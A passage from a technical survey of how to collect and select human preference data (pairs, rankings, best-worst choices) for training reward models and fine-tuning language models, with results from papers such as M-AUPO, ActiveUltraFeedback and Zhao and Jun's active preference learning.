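The upper bound has a second term, d²K⁴e^(6B)/T for the full likelihood and d²e^(6B)/T for rank-breaking, which shrinks faster with T than the first but starts out very large. With d = 5, K = 5 and B = 1, and ignoring constants, the second term is larger until about 20 million rounds with rank-breaking and 8 trillion with the full likelihood. The theorem is good evidence that the dependence on K in earlier bounds was an artifact of their proofs, but it gives little guidance for a realistic number of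 rounds.

### Experiments with M-AUPO

The synthetic tests used five features, 100 prompts and 100 answers per prompt, and ran for 200 rounds. The real-data tests took 5,000 prompts and their answers from each of TREC-DL and Nectar. They used 2,048 features from a language model, and a reward model in place of annotators. The loss fell steadily as K rose, up to ten answers in the synthetic tests and seven in the real-data tests. The table gives the final loss for K = 5 on synthetic data and K = 3 on real data. The real-data figures are rescaled and use rank-breaking.

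| Method | Synthetic, full likelihood | Synthetic, rank-breaking | TREC-DL | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Current best answer against a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

DopeWolfe's poor results are weak evidence against determinant-based selection. It designs queries for one prompt at a time, so it could not use information from other prompts, and on the real data it sampled only 1,000 candidate sets per step. In a test with a single prompt, it did slightly better than M-AUPO.

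Rank-breaking did better than the full likelihood, partly because the full-likelihood method estimated its average over rankings from only five samples. Rank-breaking was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds at K = 10, compared with 6.9 seconds for the full likelihood.

M-AUPO did not always use the longest list allowed. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, it showed 4.8 on average when the limit was seven. On synthetic data with a limit of 50, it showed about 20. Its measure of information per answer therefore favours fairly long lists, but that measure assumes that people rank 20 answers as carefully as two. The experiments also compare list lengths at an equal number of rounds, so people with K = 10 would have read five times as many answers as people with K = 2.

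### Full rankings against winner-only answers

If people read a whole list anyway, the developer can ask for the full order or just the best answer. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) works out how many replies each format needs. Its learner shows the same k items every time and must output a ranking in which any two misordered items differ in reward by less than ε. The analysis covers a broad class of noise distributions with variance at most V, including the Gumbel noise of the Plackett–Luce model.

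Up to logarithmic factors, full rankings require about V/ε² replies and winner-only answers require about V/(P_min·ε²), where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. Provably, no method can do better in the worst case for either format.

P_min matters because, when each answer names only the winner, we can estimate a weak item's reward only from how often it wins. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the reward gap between two items is the logarithm of the ratio of their winning probabilities. After n answers, an item with winning probability P has won about nP times, and the logarithm of that count has a standard error of about 1/√(nP). Reducing this error to ε takes about 1/(Pε²) answers.

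In the running example with θ = (2,2), C wins only 1.6% of the time against A and B. To estimate the gap between B and C equally well, the developer would need 7.6 times as many winner-only answers as full rankings. The problem gets worse with longer lists, since P_min cannot exceed 1/k.

This penalty depends on two features of the problem. The first is that the learner has to order the weakest items as precisely as the strongest, which a developer who mainly cares about good answers may not need. Alovisetti and colleagues point out that an earlier result avoided P_min by measuring errors in the exponentials of the rewards, which are nearly equal for two weak items, so misordering them adds little error. The second is that the learner cannot choose which items to show. A developer who can ask about B and C alone doesn't have to wait for A to lose.

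The full-ranking algorithm uses rank-breaking. It counts how often each item ranks above each other item and stops when all these frequencies are precise enough. It still achieves the best possible rate, which fits the earlier finding that rank-breaking loses only a modest constant share of the information.

A robotics experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) simulated people choosing among or ranking three or five movements of a car or a lunar lander, with 25 queries and eight runs per condition. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. When the options have equal rewards, ranking three is worth 2.33 pairwise comparisons and picking the best of five is worth 1.60, so the ranking should, if anything, have done slightly better. The paper's study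 with real users did not test rankings.

### Rankings in language-model training

All the results so far concern rewards that are linear in fixed features. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) test rankings when training a whole language model. Their method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, extends direct preference optimisation by replacing the Bradley–Terry likelihood with one for best-of-several choices or partial rankings. One version uses the multinomial logit model, and the other uses a Mallows model, in which the probability of picking an answer depends on its place in the true order, not on the size of the reward gaps.

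For each of about 64,000 prompts, they generated five answers and had a reward model rank them. They then trained Llama-3 8B on different parts of the same rankings. These are the results for the Mallows version, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge:

| Part of the ranking used | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst answers only | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Best of five | 51.2% | 36.3% |
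| Top two of five, in order | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| Top three of five, in order | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| Full ranking | 51.1% | 37.4% |

The standard error of each AlpacaEval figure is about 1.7 points, so the apparent peak at two or three could be due to chance. With equal rewards, ranking the top two of five answers gives as much information as 3.1 comparisons, and ranking all five gives as much as 5.4, but the extra information made no visible difference. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker answers is harder to judge and adds noise.

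The choice of model mattered more than the length of the ranking. Ordinary direct preference optimisation, trained on the same best and worst answers as the first row, scored 40.2% on AlpacaEval. Splitting the top-two ranking into its seven pairwise comparisons lowered the score to 38.5% and increased training time from 1.5 hours to 11.5. This seems to conflict with the success of rank-breaking in M-AUPO. Under Plackett–Luce theory, these seven comparisons should introduce no bias, so the lower score may come from training on each prompt seven times as often.

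Even the gain over direct preference optimisation is uncertain. It almost disappeared on AlpacaEval after adjusting for answer length (42.0% against 41.2%). With GPT-5-mini as judge on Arena-Hard, the top-two method scored 25.8%, against 25.9% for direct preference optimisation, although it kept a small lead on another model, Gemma-2 9B.

The pairwise baseline also required someone to read all five answers to find the best and worst. A developer collecting pairs would show people only two answers. The experiment therefore tests how to use an existing ranking rather than whether to collect one.

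### How long do people take?

Most comparisons of formats measure effort by the number of queries. The simulations in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), for example, count comparing a pair and ranking a whole group as one call each. This may be reasonable when a language model does the ranking, but a person needs longer to read more answers.

The human studies mostly compare pairs with ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions fitted images, with ten questions in each format. Ratings took 10.2 seconds on average and comparisons about 9.5, even though a comparison usually meant reading twice as much. Only five of the eight people were faster at comparing than at rating when the captions described different images, and only four when both captions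 described the same image. The paper also cites a study of paintings, where ratings took 27 seconds and comparisons 10, and suggests that comparing saves more time when the judgement is difficult.

People agreed with each other more when they compared captions than when they rated them. Minni and colleagues found that two people agreed on 95% of direct comparisons between captions of different images and 90% of those between captions of the same image, but on 85% of the comparisons implied by their ratings. Some of the difference reflects easy questions, since the captions compared across images differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale.

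*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found a similar pattern for computer-generated gestures. People finished each page about six seconds faster with pairs than with ratings, and the reliability coefficient was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. If the two coefficients are directly comparable, it would take about twice as many ratings to match the reliability of pairs, according to a standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of judgements.

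Best-worst scaling falls between pairs and full rankings. People see several items, usually four, and name the best and the worst. With four items, this settles five of the six pairs. If both choices come from one Plackett–Luce ranking of equally good items, they give as much information as 3.58 pairwise comparisons, or 93% of the information in a full ranking of four. Naming only the best gives as much as 1.5 comparisons.

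*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports that, when people judged how positive or negative terms are, three best-worst replies per term were as reliable as ten ratings. Best-worst questions therefore save time if each takes less than 3.3 times as long as a rating. Best-worst questions took 30 to 40 seconds in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022). If ratings take around ten seconds, as they did for captions, the two formats need roughly the same total time, but these times come from different tasks and different people.

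The time per question also depends on which questions the developer selects. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) used a sorting algorithm to choose which medical images an expert should compare. This cut the number of comparisons for 50 images by 83%, from 1,225 to just over 200, but the expert's total time fell by only 58%. Each comparison took 3.17 seconds instead of 1.23, presumably because sorting mainly compares images of similar quality. Any design that favours questions with unpredictable answers is likely to make each question slower too, so the saving in labels will tend to overstate the saving in money.

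There is much less evidence on full rankings. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses only pairs, on the grounds that people rank less accurately when they compare many items at once, but it gives no figures. *Comparison of Two Psychophysical Methods for Image Color Quality Measurement* (2000) mentions earlier reports in which ranking and paired comparison gave almost the same results. None of the studies described here measured how long people take to rank several long AI answers, which is what a developer most needs to know.

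### A break-even rule

Without that number, we can still work out how fast ranking has to be. Let v be the value of a query in binary comparisons. The query gives more information per minute than pairs if

(time for the query) / (time for one pair) < v.

A ranking of five equally good answers has v = 5.43, so it is worth asking for if it takes less than 5.43 times as long as comparing a pair.

If reading an answer takes r seconds and deciding between two answers already read takes c seconds, a pair takes 2r + c seconds. Sorting five answers takes up to seven decisions, so ranking them takes up to 5r + 7c seconds. The table applies this calculation to three list lengths.

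| Answers ranked, K | Value v | Time relative to a pair, if reading takes all the time | Time relative to a pair, if deciding takes all the time | Ranking is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5r |
| 5 | 5.43 | 2.5 | 7 | 3.7r |
| 9 | 12.34 | 4.5 | 19 | 2.4r |

Rankings should be clearly better when the answers are long but easy to judge once read. At K = 5, they should give about twice as much information per minute as pairs. Pairs are better when the texts are short and the decisions are hard.

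When rewards are equal and reading takes all the time, pairs give more information per minute than best-only questions. Picking the best of K items takes K/2 times as long as comparing a pair but gives only as much information as 2(K−1)/K pairs, which is less than K/2 for every K above two. Best-only replies make sense when collecting them takes no extra work, as when users of an image generator pick a picture for their own purposes.

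The rule also assumes that people are as careful with a long list as with a pair. If ranking multiplies the noise in their judgements by s, the value of the ranking falls to v/s². When K = 5 and reading takes all the time, the advantage of ranking disappears at s = 1.47. At that noise level, people who order two answers correctly 73% of the time in a direct comparison would do so 66% of the time within a ranking. Such a drop seems quite possible for tired annotators.

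Choosing pairs well narrows the gap further. With A, B, C and E, a ranking of all four is worth 2.56 well-chosen comparisons but takes twice as long to read as one pair, so the ranking's advantage for the same reading time is at most 28%.

A small pilot could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The developer would have people rank some lists and compare pairs drawn from the same lists, and time both tasks. The developer could then estimate s by fitting one reward to the rankings and another to the comparisons, because noisier replies shrink the estimated rewards in proportion.

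## When does maximising the determinant select the wrong queries?

Maximising the determinant favours queries that make the estimate of θ precise in every direction. It can select the wrong queries when a developer doesn't need all that precision, or when people don't reply as the model assumes. The design can also become out of date if the answers' features change while the reward model trains.

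### When only the order matters

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun set the narrower goal of correctly predicting the preferred answer for every pair in a pool. This requires only the sign of each reward difference zᵀθ. A wide confidence interval from 1 to 5 is enough to determine which answer is better, but a narrow one from −0.1 to 0.3 is not, because it contains zero. D-optimality and G-optimality depend only on the widths of these intervals, not on their positions.

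With n labels, the standard error of a reward difference is √(zᵀM⁻¹z/n), where M is the information per label, including outcome weights. The interval excludes zero once this error is small compared with |zᵀθ|. The number of labels a pair needs is therefore proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z/(zᵀθ)². Zhao and Jun choose the design that minimises the largest value of

√(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ|

over all the pairs, so pairs with small reward differences get more of the budget.

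This example reuses answers A, B and C from the running example but sets θ = (2, 0.5), so citing a source adds 2 to the reward and addressing the question adds only 0.5. The table shows how many labels each design needs before every 95% interval excludes zero, assuming the estimates equal the true differences. Neither design compares A with C.

| Design | Share on AB | Share on BC | Labels needed | Variance for AB (one label) |
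|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50% | 50% | 131 | 19 |
| Zhao and Jun's objective | 12% | 88% | 75 | 78 |

The second design needs 43% fewer labels to get the order right, but its estimate of the larger difference has four times the variance. This matters if the developer later uses the size of the reward to train a language model.

The objective can also waste labels. If B were better than C by only 0.05, the objective would give this pair more than 99% of the budget, although choosing C would lose very little reward. A developer could avoid this by ignoring differences below some threshold.

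### From the ideal design to a usable rule

The ideal design depends on the unknown θ, so Zhao and Jun's first algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal design to get a rough estimate of θ. In each round it computes a design for the pairs whose order is still uncertain, collects labels, and drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold that halves each round. When no pairs remain, it repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the final model to the new replies, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the replies used in the fit did not influence the choice of queries.

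Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of a lower bound that holds for any method. The constant is about 1.2 if reward differences stay below 2 and about 7 if they can reach 4. The other terms are much less practical. With 15 features and 100 pairs, the theorem's warm-up phase would need more than three million labels, while the version that Zhao and Jun tested used 75.

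Their second algorithm is simpler. At each step it picks the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|,

where D(z) is half the width of the pair's confidence interval. This is how far the interval would have to shrink on each side to exclude zero. The first term favours poorly known pairs, as determinant-based selection does, and the second favours close contests, as entropy sampling does. The balance depends on how many standard errors D(z) covers. The theorem uses about seven for 100 distinct pairs and a 5% error rate, which gives the width a lot of influence.

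Zhao and Jun give an example in which the greedy rule has a large advantage. There are d pairs, and the two items in each pair differ in only one feature, which is different for each pair. The reward difference is 1 for all but one pair. The last pair has a small difference ε, so it needs about 1/ε² labels. A rule that always asks about the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. The D-optimal design also splits the budget evenly here, because it uses exactly d queries. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, an even split needs about 44 times as many labels as the best allocation.

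This is close to the worst case for the determinant. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a design that is D-optimal at the true θ needs at most on the order of d/ε² labels, where ε is the smallest difference in the pool. Zhao and Jun do not prove a general limit for the greedy rule. The determinant also doesn't require a list of the pairs that matter. Such a list is hard to write for a reward model, because the language model will later produce answers that nobody has seen.

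### How the greedy rule performed

The main experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with fixed embeddings from Gemma 2 2B and a linear reward model. The greedy rule selected 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when fitted to these pairs than to pairs chosen by D-optimal selection, APO, entropy sampling, random selection or a threshold rule. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly. Entropy sampling nearly caught up after a slow start.

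Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to their D-optimal method not using the labels it collected. However, their formula for the method includes outcome weights calculated from the current estimate of θ, so it is unclear whether the greedy rule beat the weighted determinant or only the unweighted one.

They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule did better than every other method at all three budgets, but its lead over D-optimal selection was one of its smaller leads, and some confidence intervals included zero. For a developer who wants good final answers, the evidence against the determinant is weaker than the d/ε² example suggests.

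The round-based algorithm did best on synthetic data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The results were scored by the share of pairs whose estimated difference exceeded its uncertainty, and the algorithm optimises almost exactly this score.

### The same goal with rankings

All of this work concerns binary choices. For rankings, the objective still covers pairs, since the goal is still to order every pair correctly, but M becomes the weighted sum of the information matrices I_rank(S) of the lists. To improve a design, a developer could:

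1. Find the pair z* with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z/(zᵀθ)².
2. Calculate z*ᵀM⁻¹ I_rank(S) M⁻¹z* for each list S, which measures how much a ranking of S would reduce the variance for that pair.
3. Move some of the budget to the list with the highest value.

If several pairs are about equally bad, step 2 should use a weighted average over them, since helping only one could make another worse.

With θ = (2, 0.5), people would need to rank A, B and C about 64 times to separate every difference from zero. The best pairwise design needs 75 comparisons, so a ranking is worth only about 1.2 of them, although it is worth 2.5 D-optimal comparisons when measured by the determinant. The ranking loses most of its advantage because much of its information concerns A, whose place is easy to establish. Under the earlier time model, ranking three answers takes at least 1.5 times as long as comparing two, so pairs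 are the better choice here.

Rankings remain useful when many answers are close. If A, B and C were separated by small, equal gaps, one ranking would be worth about 2.2 pairwise comparisons chosen to determine their order. A sensible plan might be to start with rankings and switch to pairwise comparisons once only a few orderings remain uncertain.

### When the goal is a better language model

Data that train a good reward model don't always train a good language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared selection methods on both tasks. Thirty open models answered prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A group of small reward networks predicted each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and each method used these predictions to pick two answers per prompt. A language model then judged the pair. The study used the judged pairs to train a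 separate reward model and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation.

The table shows gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1. The paper treats differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

| Method | How it picks two answers | Language model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
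| InfoMax | Most uncertain win probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that are probably good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One probably good answer, one probably bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Always a large Qwen model against a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to determinant-based selection, because it selects only to reduce uncertainty. It did about as well as random selection for the reward model and worse than random for the language model. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select for large differences in quality, did well on both.

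This is hard to reconcile with the Fisher information, which is low for such lopsided pairs. Melikidze and colleagues argue that these pairs provide a cleaner training signal. Direct preference optimisation makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so the content of the two answers matters as well as the label. DeltaQwen, an extreme case, uses no labels because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better, yet it had the highest average for the language model. It was by far the worst for the reward model, and its results also fell sharply with two other fine-tuning methods.

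With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better language models than 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older uncertainty-based methods. The paper bases its claim that one sixth of the data is enough on this result. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The methods also reduced only the number of labels, since the experiments generated all 30 answers to every prompt.

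These results are a good reason not to use uncertainty alone when preparing data for direct preference optimisation, but they are weaker evidence against using the determinant for reward models. None of the methods used a determinant or chose the prompts, and choosing prompts seemed to be the main source of Dope's savings. Random selection also did fairly well for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity matters more for reward models, and the determinant explicitly rewards diversity.

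### Answers that resemble each other

The multinomial logit model wrongly predicts that a copy of one answer will take votes from all the others, which can lead a design to favour queries with repeated answers. Suppose θ = (2,2) again and people pick the best of A, B and an exact copy of B. Under the model, adding the copy lowers A's probability from 0.88 to 0.79. This makes the reply seem less predictable and raises its outcome weight from 0.105 to 0.168, so the developer appears to gain 60% more information by showing B twice. People would probably treat the question as an ordinary comparison of A with B, so the gain would not exist.

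Graßhoff and colleagues found the same effect in designs for options with several yes-or-no attributes and a price. They used probit models, in which the noise is normally distributed. With independent noise, the best set of three always contained two options with the same attributes and price, so switching from logit to probit doesn't solve the problem.

The second model attaches the noise to attributes. If two options share an attribute, they also share its noise, which cancels when people compare them. With no noise in how people judge price and at least two yes-or-no attributes, sets containing a duplicate were only 54% to 56% efficient. The best sets included two options that differed in one such attribute. When there was no price and all options were equally attractive, the best sets spread the differences as evenly as possible among the three pairs.

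Graßhoff and colleagues prove that, for binary comparisons, the same design is D-optimal whether the noise is independent or shared. The problem therefore arises only with sets of three or more. It matters for questions that ask for the best of several AI outputs, because a language model often produces similar answers to one prompt.

Maximising the determinant gives sensible designs once the likelihood includes shared noise. But the choice probabilities then require numerical integration, and Graßhoff and colleagues considered at most three options. Removing near-duplicates before computing the design is much easier. The unweighted determinant rule also avoids the problem in the example, because a copy adds no new feature difference. It ranks showing A, B and C above any mix of sets with copies.

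### Annotators who differ in skill

The standard model also assumes that everyone replies with the same amount of noise. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun give each annotator a skill β, which can differ by topic. The first answer wins with probability p = σ(βzᵀθ), and the information in a reply is

β²p(1−p)zzᵀ.

The algorithm uses the current estimate of θ to calculate this for every combination of pair and annotator, then picks the one that most increases the determinant.

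They prove that the most skilled annotator is not always the most informative. In the earlier one-feature calculation, the factor β²p(1−p) for a reward difference u is largest when β|u| is about 2.40, so the ideal skill for a difference of 4 is only β = 0.6. At that difference, the factor is 0.026 for an annotator with β = 0.5, 0.018 for β = 1 and 0.001 for β = 2. The annotator with β = 2 almost always picks the better answer, so their choices reveal very little about how much better it is. The annotator with β = 0.5 makes mistakes 12% of the time, and the frequency of those mistakes indicates the size of the difference.

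Maximising the determinant can select the wrong annotator as well as the wrong pair. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better should ask the most skilled annotator, but the determinant may be larger with someone else. The method also requires accurate knowledge of each annotator's skill, β, because otherwise their mistakes are hard to interpret. Skilled annotators are most useful on pairs with similar rewards but very different features. When the two rewards are equal, doubling β quadruples the information. Choosing pairs and annotators together can take advantage of this.

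The table shows two tests. In the first, 20 simulated annotators supplied 1,000 labels for a reward with five features. Its column, calculated from the reported determinants, gives the number of labels each method would need to match the first row. The second used Gemma 7B features and the PRISM dataset of human ratings. Each reward model chose among two to four answers, and the columns give the average human score of its choices when the algorithm selected 50 or 100 queries at a time.

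| What the determinant chose | Labels needed in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Pairs only | 1.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, unweighted rule | 2.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Annotators only | 3.4 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 8.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The simulation strongly supports determinant-based selection with outcome weights. On PRISM, using it to choose both pairs and annotators also worked best, but using it to choose only the pairs did slightly worse than random selection. This poor result could be due to having only 5,000 labels for 3,072 features, or to the algorithm filling each batch with the highest-scoring queries without checking whether they were similar. It still shows that a larger calculated determinant doesn't guarantee better choices of answers.

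Liu, Shi and Sun estimated the skills of 14 groups of annotators on 22 topics before selecting queries. A new project would first have to collect labels to estimate these skills. In simulations, their method remained stable when they overestimated the skills, but they did not test underestimates.

### Pairs that people cannot compare

D-optimal designs tend to favour close contests between very different answers. With θ = (2,2), one such contest is between E, which only cites a source, and B, which only addresses the question. People may feel unable to choose because each answer is better in a different way.

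*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four replies: better, worse, equal and incomparable. It gives each option a separate reward for each objective. The probability of a clear preference depends on the sum of the reward differences, while the probability of "incomparable" rises as those differences disagree more. If sources and relevance are separate objectives, then under one plausible choice of the model's other parameters, people would call E and B incomparable 53% of the time.

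The ordinary determinant rule works in this case if the developer discards all ties and incomparable replies. In this model, the remaining replies follow the Bradley–Terry model for total reward, so the developer only has to multiply each outcome weight by the probability of a clear preference. In the example, this lowers the share for E against B from 44% to 39%. The design barely changes, but it needs 2.8 times as many labels.

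Forcing people to choose also makes the estimated rewards depend on which pairs the developer asks about. If people without a clear preference guess, the estimated difference between A and B falls from 2 to about 0.7, and so does the difference between B and C. Comparing A with C directly would give a difference of 1.8, more than the sum of the other two. If a D-optimal design leaves out A against C, the developer won't have the data that could reveal this inconsistency.

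Learning a separate reward for each objective is even harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves reasonably has a convex log-likelihood problem. Standard software may therefore stop at a poor solution. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable replies and does not shrink with more data. A design that favours queries where the objectives conflict could make this term larger.

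Their condition for identifying the separate rewards also requires at least k(k+1)/2 distinct feature differences for k features, instead of the usual k. For 4,096 features, that is about 8.4 million. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards predict the same replies. The full information matrix then has a determinant of zero for every design, so the criterion can't rank the designs. A developer could still apply the criterion to total reward, which the replies do identify.

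### Features that change during training

The calculations above treat each answer's features as fixed, but Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole reward model. Shen and colleagues say that their last-layer method depends on an embedding that is already well trained.

If training rotates or stretches the feature space in the same way for every answer, the D-optimal design stays the same. It loses efficiency only when training changes the answers' relative positions in some other way.

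The most serious loss occurs when the model learns a distinction that the original features missed. Suppose two answers are identical except that one cites a real source and the other an invented one, and the original features don't separate them. Their feature difference is zero, so comparing them adds no information under a design based on those features. If training later adds a feature for invented sources, the existing labels may contain no information about its weight.

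Two papers give indirect evidence of how much features change during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a language model during reinforcement learning with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into separate features. About 28% of the active features had turned over by the end. The largest changes were nearly five times greater in the last layer examined than in the earliest ones, and most designs take their features from late layers. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a function that adjusts the reward worked better on fixed embeddings than on changing ones, with a final win rate of 90.8% against 87.1%. Neither experiment measured how much a preference design loses when its features change.

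In a small simulation by Liu, Shi and Sun, one of the five features depended on θ. Choosing pairs and annotators by the determinant still gave the most precise estimates, but the other four features never changed. For neural reward models, they suggest replacing z with the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to all trainable weights. This accounts for how the features respond to training, but only for small changes around the current model. A developer would also need a diagonal or low-rank approximation of the matrix.

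A simpler approach is to keep the features fixed within each batch, then retrain the model and recompute the features of every answer, including answers that people have already compared. The developer can also reserve a share q of the labels for randomly chosen pairs, which may reveal distinctions that the current features miss. The remaining labels still supply 1 − q times the information of the optimal design, so reserving 10% of the labels lowers D-efficiency by at most 10%.
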